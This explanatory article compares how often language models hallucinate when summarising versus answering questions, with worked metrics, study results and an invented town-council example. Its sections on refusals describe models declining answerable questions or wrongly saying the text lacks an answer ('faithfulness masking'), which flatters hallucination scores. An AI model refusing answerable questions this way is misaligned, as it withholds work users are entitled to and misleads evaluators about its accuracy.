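# Hallucination in summarisation and question answering: which has more, and why summaries are harder to check

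## What a summary and an answer each promise about their source

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to summarise documents and answer questions, and in both jobs the models sometimes state things that are not supported by their source, the document or passages that the user tells them to work from. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that a wrongly summarised financial statement can lead investors to put their money in the wrong place. There is no single answer to which job produces more hallucinations, because the measured gap depends on the model, the kind of question and the unit that researchers count. Checking a summary also differs from checking an answer, first because each is supposed to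 represent its source differently.

### Faithful and true

A hallucination is a statement by a model that its source does not support or, if there is no source, that is false. Faithfulness means that an output agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality means that an output agrees with the facts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how being faithful to a source differs from being true. A document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where, according to the document, they took place, and the model replies "Paris". The reply is true, but it is a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the document. "Mars" would have been faithful but false, and the error would have come from the document.

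Unfaithful claims come in two kinds. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless information adds something that the source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a similar but not identical distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One news article in their study discusses a London mayoral election without giving the year. A model and the journalist who wrote the human summary both added "2016". The year is correct, but it is still a hallucination by the paper's definition.

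Researchers define hallucination in different ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes and concludes that the field is still settling its categories. Bang and colleagues would not call a false statement a hallucination if it agrees with what the model learned in training. If a model whose training data ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host, they would call the answer outdated, not hallucinated. Many other researchers call any fluent false statement a hallucination. Readers of a published rate need to know which definition was used, because the definition shapes what a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

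A claim is the smallest statement in an output that a checker can judge by itself. The source supports, or entails, a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim as stated or implied there. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) gave professional annotators the same "stated or implied" test in *TofuEval*, a study of summaries of meetings and interviews. Paraphrases and sound inferences both pass this test.

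### Kinds of question answering

"Question answering" covers several settings, and comparisons with summarisation often mix them up.

In closed-book question answering, the model has no source and answers from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a well-known test of this kind, whose questions each have a single indisputable answer. Each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, which models answer without search or other tools. A wrong reply in these tests is a failure of factuality rather than faithfulness, because the model has no source to be faithful to.

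In open-book question answering, the model is given a source. A short-form answer is a word, phrase or sentence that usually holds a single claim, so a checker can compare it with a reference answer and look up the passage it came from. However, Xia (2026) notes in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that a correct answer may come from the model's memory instead of the passage, and therefore tests the same model on the same questions with and without the evidence.

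*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) defines long-form answers as answers of several sentences, with explanation and reasoning, that a single fact could not replace. Open-book long-form answering is very close to summarisation. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), Jacovi, Wang and colleagues gave models documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked them to answer questions, summarise or rewrite. One request was for an American appeals court's conclusion, and another was for a summary of the outcomes in a study of pregnancies. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues ran two small open models on this benchmark, and the models' responses contained 14.2 and 8.5 claims on average. Long-form answers can also be closed-book, in which case a checker has to search for evidence elsewhere.

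| Setting | What the model works from | Usual output | What a checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, short-form | Its memory | A name, date or phrase | A reference answer |
| Open-book, short-form | A supplied source | A phrase or one sentence | A reference answer and the source |
| Open-book, long-form | A supplied source | Several sentences or more | The source, claim by claim |
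| Summarisation | A supplied source | One sentence to several paragraphs | The source, claim by claim |

A dataset's name does not show whether the model was given a source text. SQuAD began as a reading-comprehension test, with questions about Wikipedia passages, but *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses its questions without the passages. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compares detection methods on "question answering" and "summarization", but both tests are closed-book. The models in the question-answering tests were given no document, and the summarisation set consists of biographies that a model wrote without a source.

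Skill in one setting does not carry over reliably to another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on closed-book questions and on long answers grounded in a document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62 percent on the document-based answers and 31 percent on the closed-book questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36 and 57 percent. Scores cannot be compared directly across the two tests, because the closed-book set keeps only questions that five other models had all missed, but the two models' order within each test can still be compared, and it reverses.

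### What a question settles in advance

A question specifies what the model must find. Each of Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions has a single fact as its unambiguous answer, and the wording usually makes clear whether that answer is a person, a place or a date. Grading then mostly means comparing two short phrases. But Jacovi and colleagues stress that for long outputs, someone has to inspect every claim.

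A request for a summary leaves the model far more to decide, because it has to choose which content matters, compress it, and link the pieces into readable text. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) called the task "underconstrained" and measured how much questions change it. They asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. Some writers covered whatever they thought important, while others had to cover the answers to three given questions. In articles averaging about 17 sentences, at least three of five writers agreed on an average of 0.63 sentences per article without questions and 1.39 with them. All five agreed on about one sentence in every 36 articles without questions and one in every four with them.

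One of the articles was about an auction of the letters that once hung over Yankee Stadium in New York. Two people who had the questions both reported the day of the sale, the owner's name and the years the letters had hung there. Of two people who wrote without them, one mentioned baseball memorabilia from another team that was also for sale, and the other gave the minimum estimate of $300,000. A good summary can include either detail or neither.

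Readers differ in the same way. *HighRES* (2019) had ten people highlight the important parts of each of 50 articles, and their choices varied substantially. Models are more consistent. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models and found that repeated runs of the same model mostly picked the same content, but those choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly. So a checker cannot assume that the model has kept what the reader would have kept, and there is no single reference summary to compare the model's summary with.

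The instructions differ as well. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, one sample prompt for question answering instructs the model to answer "based strictly on the provided context". The sample summarisation prompt requests only a one-sentence summary of the document, leaving the requirement to add nothing implicit.

Researchers in different fields assume different sources of truth. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on questions without documents might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation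 to state which sources of truth it uses and which takes precedence when they conflict. For a summary, the source of truth is usually the document, which also takes precedence in a conflict.

### How to read a detector's score

A detector is any program that labels an output or a claim as supported or unsupported, including a language model acting as a judge. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 claims, 10 of which are hallucinations. A detector flags 12 claims and is right about 6 of them.

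Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 6 of 12 here, or 50 percent. The lower the precision, the more time a checker spends on false alarms.

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Here it flags 6 of 10, so recall is 60 percent and the other four reach the reader.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For values of 0.5 and 0.6, F1 is about 0.55. If either value is very low, F1 is low too, however high the other is.

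Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on the hallucinations and one on the supported claims. This detector catches 60 percent of the hallucinations and correctly passes 84 of the 90 supported claims, or 93 percent, so its balanced accuracy is about 77 percent. Its plain accuracy is 90 percent. A detector that never flagged anything would have the same plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

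Jacovi and colleagues tested several judge models and prompts on 402 responses, the great majority of them faithful. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85 percent accuracy even though it judged 89 percent of the unfaithful responses to be faithful. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 55 percent.

F1 has a second meaning in tables of closed-book results. Cheng and colleagues calculate it from a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts, so their F1 measures the model that answers, not a detector. GPT-5 scored higher than o3, 59.7 to 57.6, because it declined to answer more often, although o3 got slightly more questions right. The response-level rate, which is the share of outputs that contain at least one hallucination, also measures the model that writes the outputs.

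### A council meeting, an answer and a summary

The following report is invented, and so is the town.

1. Norbridge town council met on 3 March to discuss a £400,000 plan to repair the town's swimming pool.
2. Councillor Joan Bell questioned the cost.
3. Councillor Ana Reyes, who drew up the plan, defended it.
4. She promised to publish the full estimate.
5. An engineer told the meeting that the repairs could close the pool for six months.
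6. Two swimming clubs asked the council to keep the pool open over the summer.
7. A resident asked whether the café beside the pool would stay open.
8. Reyes said that it would.
9. The council had planned to vote that evening but put off the vote.
10. It will now vote on 17 March.

A user asks one model when the council will vote on the plan, and it answers "17 March". The tenth sentence of the report is enough to check this answer, and the only easy mistake is to confuse the vote date with the other date in the report.

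A second model summarises the report:

1. Councillors in Norbridge, a town of 9,000 people, discussed a £400,000 plan to repair the swimming pool, and Joan Bell questioned the cost.
2. She promised to publish the full estimate.
3. The repairs will close the pool for six months.
4. The council put off its vote because two swimming clubs asked it to keep the pool open over the summer.

Each sentence has one fault. Even if Norbridge does have 9,000 people, the figure isn't in the report, so the first sentence has no basis there. The second copies the report's fourth sentence word for word, but "She" can now only refer to Bell, and it was Reyes who made the promise. The third changes the engineer's "could" to "will". The last joins two statements from the report with a "because" that isn't in it, since the council gave no reason for the delay.

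The summary also leaves out the new date of the vote. That may annoy a reader, but this kind of omission is not a hallucination because it adds no claim.

Faults like these occur in real summaries. Tang and colleagues found a summary that said a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when the source had only described a ruling that could allow it. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) has separate categories for a wrong pronoun, a wrong link between statements and information from outside the article. The first two are discourse errors, which are errors in whatever joins sentences into a text, including pronouns, the order of events, cause, contrast and who is speaking. Pagnoni and colleagues recorded no discourse errors in one of their two datasets, because every summary in it was a single sentence. A reply of "17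 March" is also too short to contain one.

Annotators often mark the exact stretch of words at fault, called a span. In the Norbridge summary the four spans are "a town of 9,000 people", "She", "will" and "because".

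## Comparing the error rates of summaries and answers

The Norbridge summary has four faults and the answer has none, but an invented example can't show how often real models hallucinate. Researchers who have measured this disagree. The study that comes closest to a fair test, from 2024, found hallucinations in about 29 percent of answers and 30 percent of summaries, and four of the six models erred more often in their answers. Other studies report large differences, some finding more errors in summaries and others finding more in answers.

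### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same model for both tasks, because error rates can differ far more between models than between tasks. It also gives the model a source text in both tasks, so that both rates measure faithfulness to the source. The same people, or the same judge model, should check both sets of outputs under the same rules. For example, the rule on whether true but unsupported additions count as errors can by itself change a rate substantially.

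The summaries and answers being compared should be similar in length, since a longer text has more places for an error, and their error rates have to use the same unit. If a 100-word summary makes twelve claims and two wrong words make one of them false, its hallucination rate is 100 percent by response, about 8 percent by claim and 2 percent by word. Researchers publish all three kinds of rate, so 3 percent in one paper and 30 percent in another may describe equally accurate models.

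### How refusals can make a model look faithful

A fair comparison also reports refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about a document, declines 40 and hallucinates in 12 of its 60 answers. Its hallucination rate is 12 percent of the questions but 20 percent of the answers. A model that declined all 100 would have a rate of zero when measured over questions.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, encountered this problem with a real model. They hid invented facts in the text of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models sets of 30 questions about it. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some needed an inference, and others tested whether the model would say that the text held no answer. The faithfulness score came from this last group. Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with a stricter one, which told it to say when something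 was not in the text and not to make anything up.

With the longest text that ChatGPT-5-mini could take, the stricter prompt raised its faithfulness score from 73 to 90 percent, but lowered its score on stated facts from 89 to 72 percent and on inferences from 88 to 68 percent. The model became more likely to say that something was missing, whether or not it was. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili clustered the facts around the middle of the text, the model scored 100 percent for faithfulness under the stricter prompt and zero on both other measures. With the plain prompt, it had scored 80 percent for faithfulness and 60 percent on each of the others. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". It doesn't happen to every model. The same change of prompt raised DeepSeek-v3.2-chat's faithfulness score from 84 to 87 percent and lowered its score on stated facts by only two points.

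Refusals can skew a comparison between tasks because a model can easily decline a question but has little reason to decline a summary. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on nine tasks and recorded how often each one responded. Thirteen of them responded to at least 99 percent of the requests for a summary. When asked to write someone's biography without a source, Llama-2-70B declined about a third of the time. In the biographies it did write, 34 percent of the facts were unsupported, against 51 percent for the smaller Llama-2-13B, which almost never declined. But the larger model had a lower utility score, which gives no credit for a refusal, at 0.43 against 0.49.

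### The same six models on both tasks

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a fair test because it used the same models and the same human annotators for both summarisation and question answering, which few other studies have done. Its models are now old, so the error rates are out of date.

The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model answered 989 questions about daily life, using only the three passages supplied with each question. Each also summarised 943 news articles, 628 from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, which researchers have long used to study summarisation, and 315 from recent news. This produced 5,934 answers and 5,658 summaries. In a third task, the models wrote overviews of restaurants and bars from structured records and customer reviews.

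Two annotators, with degrees in English, communications or a related field, independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response. Responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. The two agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 percent of the time on the exact spans. They marked conflicts with the source and also baseless information, meaning anything the source did not mention, even if it might be true. For a question about preparing for an ultrasound, the passages said that 3D scans work well between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and best between 24 and 30. A model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict. In all three tasks, though, baseless information was more common than conflict, especially in the answers.

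The annotators found hallucinations in 29.1 percent of the answers and 29.8 percent of the news summaries (30.9 percent for CNN/Daily Mail and 27.6 percent for recent news). The rate for business overviews was much higher, at 68.6 percent, partly because models often treated a blank field in the record as a "no". The form of the source affected the rate much more than whether the model was answering or summarising.

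Niu and colleagues also counted each model's hallucinated responses. Dividing those counts by 989 answers and 943 summaries gives the rates in this table, next to the number of hallucinated spans per 100 words.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Summaries with a hallucination | Spans per 100 words of answer | Spans per 100 words of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
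| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 5.7% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 22.5% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 31.3% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 46.0% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 65.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 and Mistral-7B hallucinated more often in summaries, and GPT-3.5 and the three Llama models more often in answers. GPT-3.5's gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the other five gaps probably are not. The near tie in the overall rates therefore depends on which models Niu and colleagues chose. Without Mistral-7B, the rates would be about 27 percent for answers and 23 percent for summaries.

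Similar length also contributed to the tie. The answers averaged 119 words and the summaries about 112, so both had about as much room for error. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contained more hallucinated spans. If the questions had required only a name or a date, the answers would probably have had a much lower error rate than the summaries.

But the averages hide how each model's results differ between the two tasks. A model's span count and its spans per 100 words together give a rough estimate of how much it wrote. Llama-2-7B's answers ran to about 170 words and its summaries to about 95. It made as many errors per 100 words in both tasks, so its worse record on answers may simply reflect their length. Mistral-7B wrote about 100 words in both tasks and still did much worse at summarising. GPT-3.5 wrote shorter answers than summaries, yet its answers had more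 than twice as many hallucinated spans per 100 words. Length can't explain these two models' opposite results.

The comparison is also imperfect because the passages for each question averaged 243 words, while the CNN/Daily Mail articles averaged 648. Another limitation is that the counts for each model don't show how often it refused.

### Studies in which summaries do worse

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, found a clear gap in the other direction for Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Niu and colleagues had tested. To get labelled examples for a detector, they had the model summarise 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles and answer 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o then checked each output and failed the whole output if any of it was not in the source.

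49.6 percent of the summaries passed, compared with 67.8 percent of the answers. The judge seems to have been reliable enough to detect a gap of this size, since human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. Those 70 summaries came from a second news collection, XSum, where the model's pass rate was almost the same, at 49.0 percent.

The two studies found similar failure rates for this model's summaries, 50 percent in one and 46 percent in the other. Its answers failed 32 percent of the time in Chuang and colleagues' study and 52 percent in Niu and colleagues' study, so the gap between summaries and answers depends mostly on the questions. Each of Chuang and colleagues' questions had a list of accepted answers, which invites a shorter reply than a question about preparing for an ultrasound. Shorter replies are the most likely explanation for the lower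 failure rate, but the difference could also come from the judging, since GPT-4o judged one set of answers and people judged the other.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports an apparently much larger gap. It merges six datasets, with 6,461 outputs in all, in which people had marked hallucinated spans, so that researchers could test detectors on several tasks at once. On average, the annotators had marked 4.1 percent of the words in answers based on a supplied source and 29.4 percent of the words in summaries. Despite these averages, the breakdown by dataset shows that summaries are not seven times worse.

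| Task | Dataset | Outputs | Average length in words | Average share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a source | RAGTruth | 875 | 132 | 4.1% |
| Summaries | RAGTruth | 900 | 124 | 3.0% |
| Summaries | FaithBench | 745 | 101 | 15.4% |
| Summaries | Zhou and colleagues | 1,995 | 21 | 46.6% |
| Answers without a source | FAVABench | 261 | 278 | 14.2% |
| Answers without a source | Mu-SHROOM | 154 | 46 | 32.6% |

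The figure for answers from a source comes entirely from RAGTruth. More than half of the summaries come from a dataset that Zhou and colleagues published in 2021. Four systems from before the era of large language models wrote these summaries, which Zhou and colleagues adapted from a study by Maynez and colleagues. These summaries average 21 words, and 91 percent of them contain a hallucination. Leaving them out lowers the average for summaries from 29.4 to about 8.6 percent.

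The annotators for the six datasets also followed different instructions. Some marked as few words as possible, while others marked longer stretches, which raises the rate because it is a share of words. FaithBench's annotators sorted their spans into unwanted, benign and questionable, which Huang and Lane reduced to hallucinated and not hallucinated. Huang and Lane did not check the quality of the labels they inherited. They had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that one detector had missed completely, and it attributed 64 percent of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, about one in six of all the marked spans are mistakes, but no person verified the classification.

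Summaries have a higher error rate than answers in SHAM-Bench, but the gap reflects the age of the models, the length of the outputs and the habits of the annotators as well as the task. RAGTruth is the only dataset in SHAM-Bench that uses the same models and annotators for both summaries and answers based on a source. Its annotators marked more words as errors in answers (4.1 percent) than in summaries (3.0 percent). Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to compare detectors, and they warn that guidelines and models probably account for some of the variation between tasks.

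### Studies in which answers do worse

Answers usually contain more errors than summaries when the model has no source for them. Ravichander and colleagues split each response into single facts and counted the unsupported ones. GPT-4's share of unsupported facts was 3 percent in summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 13 percent in biographies written from memory. Thirteen of the 14 models had a lower share in summaries than in biographies. The exception was Alpaca-7B, a weak early model, with 70 percent in summaries and 61 percent in biographies.

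GPT-4's hallucination rate was 86 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification. These questions asked, for instance, whether 7411 is a prime number or whether a series of flights connects two cities, and a wrong yes or no counted as a hallucination. The result reflects faulty reasoning more than invented facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, treat reasoning errors as a separate kind of failure and would not count these as hallucinations. Ravichander and colleagues did not test models on answering questions from a document, so their results can't show whether summarising is riskier than open-book answering.

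The 3 percent rate for summaries is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 both split the text into facts and judged them. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts on summaries by hand, they agreed with 91. With about 9 wrong verdicts in 100, it is hard to tell a model with a 2 percent rate from one with a 4 percent rate.

*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) tested 12 models in Arabic by having them answer 300 questions without a source and summarise 100 news articles. Native speakers checked the answers against commonly accepted knowledge and the summaries against the articles. Each model's average score combines the rates of several kinds of error and can exceed 1; lower is better. Eight models scored better on summaries and four on answers. GPT-4o scored 0.235 on answers and 0.105 on summaries, while the Arabic model Fanar scored 0.508 and 1.172.

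But the scores for the two tasks don't cover the same errors. Fabrication and inconsistency with the source count only in summaries, and general vagueness counts only in answers. Some of the errors are not hallucinations in the usual sense. For example, nearly a third of the summary score of one model, QwQ, comes from switching to languages other than Arabic. The study still shows, as Niu and colleagues' did, that the task with the higher score can differ from model to model.

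More recent closed-book results show how often even one-claim answers can be wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote *AA-Omniscience* for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

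The best models have improved a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it gets about 22 percent wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the other 10 percent.

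Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.1 that is 22 out of 32, or about 69 percent. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and a reader who took it for the share of all questions answered wrongly would overstate the errors threefold. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent and a net score of 54, which together imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and only about 5 percent wrongly. It knows fewer of the answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but guesses much less.

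A low rate of this kind doesn't prove that a model knows much. In the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model can reach that rate just by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong.

Error rates can be even higher on open-ended questions about specialist subjects. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, medicine, scientific research and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. The models under test had to cite a source for each factual statement. Outside programming, a judge model split the replies into claims, looked up the cited works and read them. A claim failed if the cited work did not exist or did not support it. About 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed without web search, and about 30 percent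 failed with it.

Web search makes the task similar to open-book answering, except that the model has to find its own source. Like a summariser, it can still misreport the right paper once it has it. Search helped more with finding real works than with reporting them accurately. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's faulty references on the research questions from 38.6 to 7 percent, while the share of claims whose content the cited work did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

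Closed-book error rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose harder subjects than those in LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented subjects. They point out that models in the GPT-5 family make errors in only about 1 percent of claims on LongFact, even without search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined to answer when the subject was made up, but tended to hallucinate when it was real but obscure, such as a rarely cited paper.

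### How errors add up over a longer output

Even if a model is equally careful in both tasks, a summary is more likely than a short answer to contain at least one error, simply because it makes more claims. Suppose that each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong. The probability that one claim is right is 1 − *p*. If the claims are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

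1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model gets 3 percent of its claims wrong, a one-claim answer is wrong 3 percent of the time, while a twelve-claim summary contains at least one error about 31 percent of the time (1 − 0.97¹²). Twelve claims is an ordinary length for a summary, between the averages for the two models that Wang and colleagues tested. A summary with 20 claims contains an error about 46 percent of the time. For a twelve-claim summary to contain an error as rarely as the one-claim answer does, the model would have to get only about one claim in 400 wrong.

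This could produce a tenfold gap in response-level rates between two tasks that a model does equally well. It also explains why summaries tend to look worse when compared with short-form answers, while Niu and colleagues found similar rates for summaries and long answers.

The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, but real errors often cluster. A model that mistakes one councillor for another may attribute three statements to the wrong person, and Fan and colleagues found that models carried some of their wrong references from one reply into the next. Clustering lowers the share of outputs with an error, because more errors fall in the same outputs. With 3 percent of claims wrong and twelve claims in each summary, the share of faulty summaries could range from 3 percent, if every claim in a faulty summary were wrong, to 36 percent, if no summary had more than one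 error.

The error rate also varies from one source document to another. If half of the documents caused no errors and the other half caused errors in 6 percent of claims, the average would still be 3 percent. About 26 percent of twelve-claim summaries would then contain at least one error, compared with 31 percent if every document were equally hard.

Niu and colleagues' counts for Llama-2-7B allow a rough test of the assumption, with spans in place of claims. Their annotators marked 1,010 spans in the model's 989 answers. If those spans had been scattered at random, about 64 percent of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 52 percent did. The annotators marked 517 spans in the 943 summaries. Random scattering would have put at least one in about 42 percent of the summaries, and 46 percent had one. So this model's errors clustered in its answers but not in its summaries.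 Faulty answers had two marked spans on average, while most faulty summaries can have had only one, which makes faulty summaries easier to miss.

Readers can also use the formula to compare rates that use different units. Ravichander and colleagues found that 4 percent of the facts in Llama-2-7B's summaries were unsupported, while the other two studies found that 46 and 50 percent of summaries failed. All three results could be right, because at 4 percent per fact, a summary with only about 15 facts has a 46 percent chance of containing an error, and one with about 17 has a 50 percent chance.

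The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-4. If 3 percent of its facts were unsupported, about 31 percent of twelve-fact summaries would contain an error, but Niu and colleagues' annotators found one in only 8 percent of its summaries. Errors may cluster in the same summaries, which could explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5, the judge, may also have marked supported facts as unsupported. A judge that errs on 9 facts in 100 could produce most of a 3 percent rate by itself, and the calculation compounds those mistakes over the whole summary.

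## Why models add or distort things when they summarise

Researchers have proposed several causes of hallucination in summaries. The source may be very long, or the relevant content may be in the middle of it. The task requires the model to compress and reword the source, and the model may give the source too little weight or draw on its memory instead. Most of these causes also affect answers that a model writes from a source, which is consistent with the nearly equal hallucination rates that Niu and colleagues found for the two tasks. The evidence is mostly correlational, so it shows where errors occur more clearly than why they occur.

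### Longer sources

A longer source gives a model more people, dates and events to mix up. To test whether errors increase with length, Niu and colleagues left out the shortest and longest 5 percent of sources for each task and divided the rest by length into three equal groups. The table gives the average number of hallucinated spans per response, with source length in brackets.

| Task | Shortest sources | Middle group | Longest sources |
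|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.29 (176–368 words) | 0.36 (368–587) | 0.44 (587–1,422) |
| Answers | 0.50 (131–187 words) | 0.51 (187–288) | 0.49 (288–400) |
| Business overviews | 1.51 (178–273 words) | 1.48 (273–378) | 1.49 (378–731) |

Errors per summary rose by about half from the shortest articles to the longest, while errors per answer and per overview stayed flat. Niu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sources for answers and overviews are more structured, so extra length doesn't make them much harder to understand. That is plausible for the business records, which list fields such as parking and Wi-Fi, but less obviously so for the answers, whose sources were three passages of ordinary text. Having a question to answer may matter more, because the model can skip irrelevant text, whereas a summariser has to take in the whole article.

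The sources for the answers also varied much less in length. The longest, at up to 400 words, were hardly longer than the shortest third of the news articles, so the flat rate can't show how well the models would answer questions about a 1,000-word article.

Longer articles may also have more hallucinations in their summaries simply because those summaries are longer and have more room for errors. The study's two news collections allow a rough check. The CNN/Daily Mail articles averaged 648 words and their summaries 124, with 0.39 hallucinated spans per summary. The recent articles averaged 369 words and their summaries 89, with 0.32 spans per summary. That is about 0.32 spans per 100 words of summary for the longer articles and 0.36 for the shorter ones. The collections differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that longer summaries account for at least part of the increase in hallucinations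 per summary.

Later models also do worse on longer articles, at least by an automatic measure. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, rebuilt its public leaderboard in late 2025. The old version used 1,000 articles, while the new one uses more than 7,700, on subjects from sport to medicine and law, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model summarises every article, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, counting those below 0.5 as hallucinated.

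At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Several reasoning models, which work through a task in writing before answering, did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. These figures are from late 2025, and the models' developers have since released newer ones.

When Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. They were also consistently higher for the half of the articles it classed as complex. The complex articles include a passage from a technical manual about the pins that control how a processor starts up, and the simple ones include a news feature about panic attacks.

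Three features of the leaderboard make these results harder to interpret:

- The prompt limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length, so a long article permits a long summary, with more claims that could fail.
- Detectors lose accuracy on long sources, so some of the increase could come from HHEM and not from the models.
- The prompt tells models not to infer anything. A model that draws a sound conclusion from the article breaks this rule, even though the article supports the conclusion. This might count against reasoning models in particular, but the published rates don't show whether it does.

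Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. Its list of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95 percent of the articles, so a model can't get onto the list by declining the difficult ones.

Vectara's own researchers have pointed to the limits of current detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced a second judge, FaithJudge, a language model that works from a pool of hallucinations that people have marked. It covers answers and overviews of structured data as well as summaries. The leaderboard Vectara rebuilt some months later still uses HHEM.

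### Content in the middle

Length may also matter because models make poorer use of content in the middle of a long input. Researchers had already reported this "lost in the middle" effect in question answering. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili saw an extreme case when they clustered their invented facts around the middle of Balzac's text. A model that neglects content usually refuses or replies wrongly when asked a question about it, but in a summary it may still mention the content and get it wrong.

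Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, looked for this effect in summaries of six collections of documents. Most inputs had five parts, either separate documents or sections of one scientific paper. They used a small detector called MiniCheck to score how well each part of the input supported each summary sentence. They matched each sentence to the part with the highest score and kept that score.

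Matching each summary sentence to the document it reports separates faithfulness from coverage. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each accurately reporting a different one of five documents. This matching correctly shows that the summary is 100 percent faithful. If a checker instead compared the whole summary with one document at a time, it would find support for only one sentence in five, and the summary would look 20 percent faithful to each document.

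In four of the six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle parts of the input than to the first and last. The pattern was less regular in the other two. In one, which had 100 documents per input, GPT-4o and Claude Opus did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

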